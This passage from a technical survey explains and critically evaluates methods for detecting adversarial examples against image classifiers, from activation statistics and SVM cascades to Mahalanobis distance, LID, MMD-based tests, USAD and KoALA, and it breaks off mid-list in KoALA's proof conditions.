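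An experiment on MNIST shows how much the trace an attack leaves in an image can depend on the classifier under attack. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, predicted each pixel from its eight neighbours and averaged the prediction errors, giving less weight to pixels in noisy surroundings. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, which produced no false alarms on the test set. Against an ordinary classifier, the detector caught 53% of PGD examples at a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all of them at 0.3. When they attacked a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the detector caught 4.7% at a budget of 0.3.

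Schöttle and colleagues found that PGD changed more pixels in a uniform way when it attacked the hardened classifier, so each changed pixel still resembled its neighbours. The hardened classifier was also much harder to fool at that budget, and detection improved at larger budgets, reaching 85% at 0.4. They then combined the detector with the hardened classifier, counting an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it or the classifier still labelled it correctly. The combination stopped at least 96% of attacks at every budget they tried. The attacker knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector.

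## Summary statistics of a network's activations

An attacker can craft a perturbation that keeps neighbouring pixels similar, as PGD did against Schöttle and colleagues' hardened classifier. But the attack must still change the label, which the classifier computes from its activations, so the activations at some layer must change enough to put the image in another class.

An adversarial change to an image can be easier to see in a network's activations than in the pixels. Each unit computes a weighted sum, like the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a larger shift in the unit's value. Each layer then passes its shifted outputs to the next. If a unit's values stay within a narrow range on clean images, a change that was too small to notice in the pixels may be noticeable in that unit.

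Developers summarise a network's activations before passing them to a detector, because there are far too many to use directly and many depend on where things are in the picture. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, slides 64 small filters over a 224-by-224 image and produces 3.2 million values. A linear detector with a separate weight for each value could perfectly separate a few thousand clean and attacked training images and still fail on new ones. If a dog moves from left to right in the picture, thousands of values change, but the maximum and median of each filter's outputs stay almost the same.

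### Convolutional filter statistics

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) first compared 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs with 4,000 adversarial examples inside a VGG network. The adversarial examples were made with L-BFGS, an attack that searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Li and Li computed the principal components of one layer's activations. Along the first two components, the adversarial examples lay in the middle of the clean images. Along some of the last components, such as the 3,547th, a number of adversarial examples lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the clean mean. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a similar pattern in the pixels.

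The attack also lowered the network's largest logits. Clean images had on average one class with a logit above 20, while only about 1 in 100 attacked images had any such class. The attacked images still received confident labels because their other logits had fallen even further. For example, with two classes, logits of 22 and 18 give the leading class a probability of 98.2%, and logits of 12 and 7 give it 99.3%.

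A detector that used the last principal components exceeded 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it. Those components barely affect the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces of the attack from them and still fool the classifier.

One method uses the outputs of convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. For each filter, it records the grid's minimum, maximum, and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It also projects the filter outputs at each position onto the principal components of clean activations, divides each coefficient by its standard deviation on clean images, and averages the absolute values over all positions. A layer with $K$ filters therefore gives $6K$ numbers, or 384 for the first layer of VGG-16.

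A cascade of SVMs uses these numbers one layer at a time:

1. The first SVM examines the statistics of the first layer. If an image is clearly on the clean side, the cascade accepts it and stops.
2. The remaining images go to a second SVM, which examines the statistics of the first two layers together.
3. The process continues through the later layers, and the cascade flags any image that no stage has accepted.

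This saves work because most clean images are easy to recognise. In early tests on VGG-16, the first layer alone cleared more than 80% of them without letting an attack through. However, an attack can escape at any stage. Li and Li set the thresholds so that each stage kept 97% of attacked images on AlexNet (a classifier from 2012) and 98% on VGG-16. This leaves $0.97^5$, or 86%, of attacked images after five stages on AlexNet and 83% after nine stages on VGG-16.

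The cascade's accuracy was 83.4% on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16. The test set contained 5,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 71%. The best single layer reached 79% on AlexNet and 84% on VGG-16.

Li and Li then tested the AlexNet detector, without retraining it, on images from an evolutionary algorithm. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, with an AUROC of 0.982. These images were much easier to detect because they were strange patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as objects, rather than photographs with a small perturbation. Their statistics were very different from those of photographs even in the first layer. The result is good evidence that the detector recognises unnatural images, but little evidence that it would detect small perturbations from an unfamiliar attack. Li and Li also got an AUROC above 0.90 on DeepFool images, but with a new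 detector trained on images from that attack.

### Anomaly feature vectors

*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes DeClaW, a system that summarises a whole layer. DeClaW takes the values that enter the last batch normalisation layer (a layer that rescales activations) of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. It reduces these 40,960 values, arranged in 640 channels of 8 by 8, to 176 features.

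It first measures the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each channel $c$ on clean images. For a new image, it converts each value $v$ into a standardised score $z = (v-\mu_c)/\sigma_c$ and sorts the scores into three regions: low (at most −1), middle, and high (at least 1). For each region $S$, and for the low and high regions together, it computes

$$C(S) = \text{the number of scores in } S, \qquad Z(S) = \sum_{k \in S} z_k.$$

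Counting the scores outside the middle region makes a faint change easier to detect. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, about 13,000 of the 40,960 fall outside that region. An attack that makes the curve 3% wider puts nearly 600 more outside. If the scores were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 94. Real activations are far from independent, and clean images differ in content, so the actual advantage is smaller.

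The 176 features include:

- 25 counts, sums and ratios for the regions, such as the share of all scores that are high;
- 25 features that record which of these are unusually low or high compared with clean images, and how many are;
- 72 features from a histogram with 23 bins, including the count in each bin and its difference from the clean average;
- the results of five statistical tests that check, for example, whether the values have the same mean or variance as clean ones.

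The rest include Wasserstein distances (the least work needed to reshape one histogram into another), positions along a few principal and class-separating directions, and the labels of similar feature vectors from the training data. A small neural network uses all 176 numbers to classify the image as clean or as the product of a particular kind of attack.

On CIFAR-10, DeClaW detected 96% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 7% of clean images. The 11 attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Square. All 11 were also in the training data, so these figures don't show how DeClaW would perform on an unseen attack. On CIFAR-100, it detected 88% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 21% of clean images, though Manohar-Alers and colleagues had not tuned it for that dataset.

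DeClaW could also identify the type of attack with about 93% accuracy, but only after attacks that it often confused were merged into groups. One group contained six of the 11 attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Square. DeClaW distinguished PGD from Carlini–Wagner almost perfectly.

### Random subspace analysis

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, fitted a detector to clean images alone. They used the last layer before the output, which has 512 activations in the ResNet-18 classifier. Averaging these over the clean images of each class gives one prototype per class. The detector then handles a new image as follows:

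1. Multiply its activations $z$ by a matrix $R$ of random numbers with 16 rows, which gives a list of 16 numbers, $\hat z = Rz$.
2. Multiply every class prototype by the same matrix.
3. Find the prototype nearest to $\hat z$ and note its class.
4. Repeat with eight different matrices, and flag the image if too few of them give the same class.

If seven of the eight matrices give "frog" and one gives "lorry", the agreement is 87.5%. The defender chooses the lowest acceptable agreement without needing any attacked images.

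Random projections roughly preserve distances, but a projection to 16 numbers typically makes a squared distance about 35% too large or too small. Suppose a clean frog image has a squared distance of 50 from the frog prototype and 150 from the lorry prototype. Nearly every projection keeps the frog prototype nearer. If an attack changes these distances to 105 and 95, the errors are much larger than the gap between them, so the nearest class varies between projections. Drenkow and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which an attack manipulates certain fragile features and each projection weights those features differently.

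The results fit the idea that the method needs some distortion. Increasing the projections from 16 numbers to 128 made them more accurate, but the AUROC against FGSM fell from 0.955 to 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.954 to 0.824 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Using more matrices helped, with the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.768 with two matrices to 0.974 with 32.

With eight matrices and about 400 clean images for the prototypes, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 across both datasets, three classifiers and six kinds of altered image. Two older detectors, which use Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (both explained in the next section), scored between 0.30 and 0.79. They were at a disadvantage because Drenkow and colleagues had replaced their original decision rules with ones that needed only clean data. The Mahalanobis detector scored exactly 0.500 in every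 test on one classifier, which suggests a failed fit rather than a weak feature. With ten times as many clean images, that detector scored 0.83 to 0.90 on the other two classifiers.

Random subspace analysis did worse on harder tests. On mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 against the gradient-based attacks, even with 32 matrices and 2,000 clean images. Against CIFAR-10 attacks designed to produce a particular wrong class, it was 0.86 to 0.89 for PGD, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner, but only about 0.52 for FGSM. An attack that moves an image close to the wrong prototype would produce the same wrong class under almost every projection, so the detector would miss it.

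The method may respond to any image that falls between classes, whether or not anyone attacked it. It detected images misclassified because of random noise with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, about the same as for real attacks. The tests also left out clean images that the classifier misclassified. Many of those probably fall between classes too, so in use the method would likely raise more false alarms than it did in the tests.

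### Contrastive auxiliary networks

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) trains the projections instead of drawing them at random, again using only clean images. Its method, U-CAN, leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of 12 to 16 layers. The auxiliary network combines the layer's channels into a fixed number of new ones, averages each over all positions, and scales the resulting vector to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre on the same sphere, and training adjusts both the projection and the centres.

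The training loss, ArcFace, comes from face recognition:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the image and the centre of its own class $y$, $\theta_j$ is the angle to the centre of another class $j$, $m$ is a margin and $s$ is a scale factor. Suppose an image is 40° from its own centre and 60° from the nearest other one. It is already classified correctly, but with a margin of 30° the loss treats the 40° as 70°, so training keeps pulling the image towards its own centre. Clean images end up in tight, well-separated clusters. This reduces $\sigma$ in the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$, so the same shift should be easier to detect.

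U-CAN produces features but doesn't decide which images to flag, so Mizrahi and colleagues fed the features to two existing detectors. Like U-CAN, these detectors needed no attacked images for training. DKNN compares an image with its nearest clean neighbours at several layers, and DNR trains SVMs on several layers and combines their outputs. The tests used three datasets (CIFAR-10, photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and six ImageNet classes) and three classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT).

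The table gives average F1 scores at a budget of 8/255. F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flagged images that are attacked, here multiplied by 100. If half the test images are attacked, a detector that flags every image scores 66.7.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DKNN with U-CAN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
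| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| DNR with U-CAN | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

Most of DNR's improvement came from cases where it had failed completely. On the ImageNet classes with ViT, its score against AutoAttack was 66.4, no better than flagging every input, and U-CAN raised it to 95.4. With VGG-16 on the same images, adding U-CAN lowered DNR's score from 98.0 to 81.5. The learned features made DNR more consistent across classifiers, but considerably worse where the original activations had worked well.

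Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 separately for every combination of attack, classifier and dataset. A defender with only clean images couldn't do this, so the scores are higher than that defender should expect. Training was also slow, taking up to 1,500 passes over the data, compared with 250 for the classifiers.

### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) combines simple activation statistics with a learned model of how they relate across layers. It represents each run of the classifier as a graph. Each node stands for one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer, and carries three statistics: the mean of its activations, their $L_2$ norm (overall size) and the share that are inactive. NeuroTrace drops nodes with very low activation, connects the rest where one layer feeds the next, and labels these connections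 with values derived from the classifier's weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph as coming from an attacked input or not.

The classifier's weights are the same for every image, so the connections alone carry no information about the attack. Only the three statistics and the set of remaining nodes differ between images. The graph might still help by revealing unusual combinations of activity in connected layers. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave testing this to future work, so it is unclear how much the graph adds to the statistics alone.

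They trained on 800 clean and 800 attacked CIFAR-10 images for each attack and tested on 200 of each. When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy ranged from 96.75% for FGSM to 99% for SIA, an attack built to fool classifiers that the attacker can't inspect. The AUROC was at least 0.994 for every attack. At a 1% FPR, the TPR was between 89% and 99%, but these rates are imprecise because that FPR allows only two false alarms among the 200 clean images. A single detector trained on all six attacks reached at least 99.75% accuracy on each.

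The harder test was to train on white-box attacks and test on black-box ones, or the reverse, and accuracy was between 96.67% and 100%. The reported figures are consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack, where one mistake gives 98.33% accuracy. With so few images, a detector that catches all 30 attacks could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 90%.

The perturbations were also unusually large, with a budget of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 76/255, more than nine times the common 8/255. Attacks of that size should be much easier to detect, so the results can't be compared directly with those from smaller budgets. NeuroTrace also separated clean and attacked inputs perfectly on two malware classifiers, though Ben Hmida and colleagues tried only one attack on each.

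NeuroTrace's reported processing times for a CIFAR-10 image are inconsistent. The description of the method gives 15 to 25 milliseconds, but the measurements give 16 to 21 seconds. The longer time is probably right, because the discussion of the measurements also mentions tens of seconds and recommends NeuroTrace for offline analysis. Each graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 connections and takes up 5.3 megabytes.

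### Data, cost and dependence on one classifier

The amount of data a detector needs depends largely on whether it trains on attacks, and less on whether people chose its features by hand.

| Detector | Features | Data used to fit it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Six chosen statistics per filter | 45,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images | One SVM per layer, until an image passes |
| DeClaW | 176 chosen statistics | 42,000 clean and 72,200 attacked feature vectors | Generating 11 kinds of attack |
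| Random subspaces | Agreement among random projections | About 400 clean images | About 65,000 extra multiplications per image |
| U-CAN | Learned projections | Clean training images | Up to 1,500 passes over the training data |
| NeuroTrace | Three chosen statistics per node, combined by a learned network | 800 clean and 800 attacked images per attack | Probably 16 to 21 seconds per image |

Random subspace analysis needs by far the least computation, since its 65,000 multiplications are negligible next to running the classifier. Of the methods tested on ImageNet photographs, it had the weakest results, though any ranking is uncertain because the attacks and measures differed. U-CAN needs no attacked images for training, but its training is slow and has to be repeated for every classifier. A comparison that tested all five detectors on the same classifier and attacks, with thresholds set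 on clean images alone, would be more useful to a defender.

All five depend on the classifier they were built for, because two networks trained on the same task usually organise their activations differently. Channel 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, and the layers may have different sizes. A minimum or a histogram can be computed for any network, but its normal range has to be measured again. For random subspaces, this means computing new prototypes from a few hundred clean images. A learned detector usually has to be retrained.

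*GraphRectify* is designed to reduce the training a detector needs when a new classifier replaces an old one. It projects the activations of four layers into lists of 128 numbers and trains a graph neural network on them. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays fixed, and only the new projections and a small correction to each list have to be learned. GraphRectify calculates the correction by comparing the new classifier's activations with the old one's on the same image, so every input also needs a full pass through the old classifier.

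The tests covered three classifier replacements, including one from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, which has a quite different design. GraphRectify had a higher average AUROC than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its advantage was clearest when there was plenty of data for the new classifier, and training from scratch remained competitive when data was scarcest. This limits GraphRectify's value, because a defender with very little data has the most to gain from reusing an old detector.

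## Distances and densities in activation space

Random subspace analysis and U-CAN both compare an image's activations with the centre of a class. Other detectors also measure how clean images are spread around that centre, or how many of them lie near the image being tested.

If we treat the activations of a layer as coordinates, a layer with 512 activations turns an image $x$ into a point $\phi(x)$ in a 512-dimensional activation space. Training pulls clean images of the same class together, so frogs form one cluster and lorries another. But the classifier assigns a class to every point, including those in the empty regions around and between the clusters.

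Suppose that, along some direction, frogs cluster around 0 and lorries around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the border between the classes lies at 5. An attack that moves a frog from 0 to 6 changes its label to lorry, because the label depends only on the side of the border. But hardly any clean lorries lie at 6, four standard deviations from the centre of their class, so the scores in this section, which depend on where the clean images lie, can detect the attack. They would probably miss an attack that moved the frog all the way to 10.

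### Kernel density and nearest neighbours

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated the density of clean images around a new one. If the classifier assigns the image to class $t$, the score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{h^2}\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{N_t}$ are the clean training images of class $t$ and $\phi$ usually comes from the last layer before the output. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly an image's contribution fades with distance. A low $K$ suggests an attack.

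With a bandwidth of 2, three clean images at distances 1, 2 and 3 give a density of 0.42. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 give 0.007, about 60 times less. With a bandwidth of 10, the two densities are 0.95 and 0.78, so most of the contrast is gone. With a very small bandwidth, even a clean image has a density near zero unless it has an almost identical neighbour.

Nearest-neighbour scores need no bandwidth. The simplest is the distance from $\phi(x)$ to the $k$-th nearest clean image. Another is how many of the $k$ nearest clean images belong to the class the classifier assigned to $x$. If the classifier labels an image as a lorry but eight of its ten nearest neighbours in an earlier layer are frogs, the image is suspicious. DKNN, which Mizrahi and colleagues combined with U-CAN, is a detector of this kind.

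The defender has to store the clean activations and search them for every new image. Storing 512 four-byte activations for each of 50,000 images takes about 100 megabytes per layer.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A clean photograph of an unusual lorry may have few close neighbours, so a detector that relies on raw distances could mistake it for an adversarial example. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) reduces this problem by using only the ratios between distances. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed LID as a detector feature in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

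LID describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius of the search. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of points inside it. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest clean images, from smallest to largest, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

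If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios of each distance to the largest are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is the negative reciprocal of that average, is about 1.7. For a second image with neighbours at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.12 and the estimate is about 8.5. A score based only on the distance to the fourth neighbour would be the same for both images. Multiplying all the distances by ten would leave both estimates unchanged, so a sparse region doesn't raise LID by itself.

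Ma and colleagues interpret the difference as one of dimension. Similar clean images vary in relatively few ways, such as pose and lighting, so their neighbourhoods have a low dimension. A perturbation can move an image in directions in which clean images hardly vary, into a region with many more dimensions.

A high estimate doesn't prove that, however, because it may only mean that the image lies well off to one side of the clean data. Suppose the clean points lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Measured from position 0 on the line, LID is 1.7. Measured from a point 10 units to the side of position 0, the distances are 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and LID is about 26, although the clean points still form a line. A detector can use a high LID equally well in either case.

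#### Small reference batches

Searching the whole training set for every image is slow, so LID detectors usually search a small random batch of clean images. The estimate is noisy if it uses few neighbours. When points spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, estimates from four neighbours average $2d$, twice the correct value, with a standard deviation of $2d$. If the true dimension is 2, about 7% of estimates exceed 8.5 and about 15% fall below 1.7, so both of the four-neighbour examples could come from the same kind of region. With 20 neighbours, the average is $1.1d$ and the standard deviation is $0.27d$.

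Taking more neighbours from the same batch makes the estimate less local. A batch of 100 images from ten equally common classes contains only about ten of any one class. With 20 neighbours, at least half would usually come from other classes, and the estimate would partly describe how the class clusters are arranged. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a batch of 100 of its photographs would usually contain no image of the assigned class. An image's score also changes from batch to batch, which widens the spread of scores for clean images.

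LID detectors compute one estimate per layer and combine the estimates with a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, LID's performance fell to near chance on unseen PGD examples, probably partly because the method relies on the attacks used in training.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored clean images with a mean for each class and a single description of how images spread around those means. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The procedure is:

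1. Average the activations of the clean training images in each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract the class mean from each clean image's activations, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the results for all classes together. It records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

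$$M(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

4. Repeat this at several layers to get one score per layer.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which clean images vary little. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 gives a squared distance of about 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 20, although the Euclidean distance is the same. An attack that breaks the usual relationship between activations can therefore produce a large distance even if each activation stays within its normal range.

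This signal becomes harder to detect as the number of activations grows. For a single class whose clean activations follow a bell curve in 512 dimensions, the squared distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An attack that shifts an image by 8 standard deviations in one direction adds 64 to the squared distance on average, which is only twice its standard deviation. At an FPR of 5%, the detector would catch roughly 60% of such attacks. A detector that measured only the affected direction would catch practically all of them, but the defender would have to know that direction.

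#### One covariance matrix or many

Sharing one covariance matrix across the classes provides more data for estimating it, but requires assuming that all classes spread out in the same way. A matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 separate entries, and 500 images of one class are too few to produce a matrix that can be inverted. Pooling 100 such classes gives 50,000 images. However, if one class has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and another, equally common class has 3, the shared value is about 2.2. An attacked image four standard deviations from the centre of the tighter class is then only 1.8 shared standard deviations away.

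Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* by giving each class its own covariance matrix, built from a part common to all classes and a part specific to that class. They also limited the influence of corruption in the clean data. One version of their method keeps only the subset of images whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most tightly packed subset. Another discards individual activation values. They first reduced the number of activations with a random projection to keep the matrices manageable.

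In July 2026, they compared their method with LID and with Lee and colleagues' 2018 Mahalanobis detector. They tested on datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using the attacks FGSM, BIM (PGD without the random start), Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The new method matched or beat the older ones in simpler settings, such as CIFAR-10 with FGSM or BIM. It did worse than the Mahalanobis detector in harder settings, such as CIFAR-100 with Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool.

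Zhang and colleagues suggest that estimating so many related matrices becomes unstable when there are many classes and dimensions. This explanation is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The shared matrix may describe each class less accurately, but it is estimated from far more data.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

All the scores so far apply to one image at a time. A defender can also collect a set of recent inputs and test whether they follow the same distribution as clean ones. Averaging over many images may reveal a shift that is too faint to notice in one.

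In the earlier example, an attack shifts a feature by only 0.2 standard deviations. The feature's average over 100 images varies a tenth as much as its value for a single image. If an attacker has altered all 100, the average shifts by 2 of its own standard deviations, and a test with a 5% FPR detects the attack about 64% of the time. If the attacker has altered only 20 of them, the average shifts by 0.4 of its standard deviations, and the test detects the attack about 11% of the time.

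Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea from the average of one feature to the whole distribution. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, for example 1 if they are identical and nearly 0 if they are very different. If $x$ and $x'$ are random clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are random inputs from the source under test, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

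Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among clean inputs, 0.5 among the new inputs and 0.4 between the two groups. The squared discrepancy is then $0.6 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. If both groups follow the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero, apart from random variation in the samples.

A permutation test checks whether the measured discrepancy is too large to be random variation. It pools the two sets, randomly splits the pool into sets of the original sizes, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. If the original discrepancy exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, the test raises an alarm. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% per set, provided that clean inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the reference images.

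#### How many inputs the test needs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on raw inputs, not activations. They used MNIST, a set of Android apps and a small medical dataset. For each attack, they measured how many adversarial examples it took for all 200 repetitions of the test to raise an alarm. It took 50 for FGSM on all three datasets. On MNIST, it took 100 for JSMA and 10 for an attack on a support vector machine. Another MNIST attack, on a decision tree, changed about one pixel per image, and the test could not reliably detect it even with 500 images.

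The measured discrepancies help explain these differences. The table gives averages over sets of 1,000 MNIST images.

| Change to the images | MMD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |

The test detects a change in the distribution, whatever its cause. Mirroring, which involves no attacker, had a larger effect than the weaker FGSM attack, and blur had a larger effect than the stronger FGSM attack. (According to the text, blur significantly raised only the energy distance, a related measure, but the table shows a rise in MMD instead.)

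Grosse and colleagues also tried comparing each input only with clean inputs of one class. On the Android apps, grouping by predicted class reduced the number of FGSM examples needed from 50 to 10. On MNIST, it made no difference for any of the attacks. Grouping MNIST images by their original class did help, but a defender doesn't know the original class of an attacked image.

The statistical test can flag a set of inputs but can't identify which of them triggered the alarm. To find individual adversarial examples, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for them. On MNIST, the retrained classifier detected 99.9% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.28, close to the one used in training, and 84% of JSMA examples. Unlike the statistical test, this approach requires training on attacks.

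### USAD

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) aims to reduce the number of inputs required. It uses activations from the last layer before the output. Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mainly responds to a shift in the centre of the activations, while attacks often change how spread out or unstable the activations are. With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions, so this weakness mainly affects small sets of inputs.

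The first of USAD's two measures, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of activations in the two sets. With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, the spread $V$ of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its members, and the discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{new}})^2.$$

If the average similarity is 0.7 among clean inputs and 0.4 among new ones, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.6, and the discrepancy is 0.09. The discrepancy would be the same if the new inputs were less spread out than the clean ones by the same amount.

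The other measure, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), describes how each input responds to noise. It adds random noise to an input several times, records the activations each time and computes their covariance matrix. Large entries mean that the activations are unstable, as expected for an image close to the border between two classes. PCD is the MMD between the covariance matrices of the clean inputs and those of the new inputs.

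USAD combines the two as

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ comes from repeatedly comparing sets of clean images. As in the Mahalanobis distance, its inverse gives more weight to measures that normally vary little, and it avoids counting the same evidence twice. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

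The table shows how often each test raised an alarm on CIFAR-10, at a 5% significance level, when every input in the set was a PGD example with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD is an earlier test that applies MMD to activations, and MMD-DUAL combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 83% | 100% |
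| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Variance discrepancy accounted for most of USAD's advantage. On its own, it beat USAD on sets of 50 inputs that were mostly clean. With 20 adversarial examples in the set, variance discrepancy flagged the set 99.8% of the time and USAD 90%. With only 10, the rates were 78% and 35%, and none of the four competing MMD-based methods exceeded 10% in that test. Adding PCD therefore made detection harder when attacks were sparse. PCD helps mainly when the attacker tries to evade detection, which a later section covers.

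Even 10 adversarial examples out of 50 is a high proportion for many systems. If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, about 95% of sets of 50 contain none, and most of the others contain only one. So USAD is better suited to detecting a burst of attacks than isolated ones. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes in the inputs may trigger the test. If the reference set contains ten equally common classes and users start uploading mostly pictures of frogs, the spread of the activations will probably change even without an attack.

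### KoALA

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, October 2025) returns to judging single inputs. Like random subspace analysis, it represents each class by a prototype, but it measures an input's closeness to the prototypes in two ways. It flags the input if the two measures give different closest classes, and otherwise labels it with the class they agree on.

KoALA first rescales the activations so that they are all positive and sum to 1. Let $p$ be the rescaled activations of an image and $c$ a class prototype, each with $d$ coordinates. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

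$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\log\frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

The other, which Li and Shoukry call an $L_0$ distance, counts the coordinates where the image and the prototype differ by more than $\tau$ times their average difference. By default, $\tau$ is 0.75.

Suppose the frog prototype is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the lorry prototype is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and an attack moves a frog image to (0.02, 0.30, 0.20, 0.48). The image is closer to the lorry by KL divergence, at 0.13 compared with 1.04 for the frog. But it is closer to the frog by the number of coordinates that differ by more than the threshold, which is two for the frog and four for the lorry. KoALA flags the image because the two measures give different classes.

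Li and Shoukry describe KL as sensitive to dense changes, which alter many coordinates slightly, and the count as sensitive to sparse changes, which alter a few coordinates heavily. "Sensitive" is a little misleading, because in the example a sparse change flips the choice based on KL but not the one based on the count, and a diagram of the method shows the same pattern. The difference between the two measures' reactions is what matters.

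The count's threshold depends on the average difference, so an image that differs from a prototype by the same tiny amount in every coordinate gets the largest possible distance. This may be partly why KoALA needs its classifier fine-tuned on clean images. Without fine-tuning, only 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly and accepted.

#### The conditions of the proof

Li and Shoukry prove that no perturbation can make both measures choose the same wrong class if the following conditions hold:

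- The activations and prototypes are positive and sum to 1.
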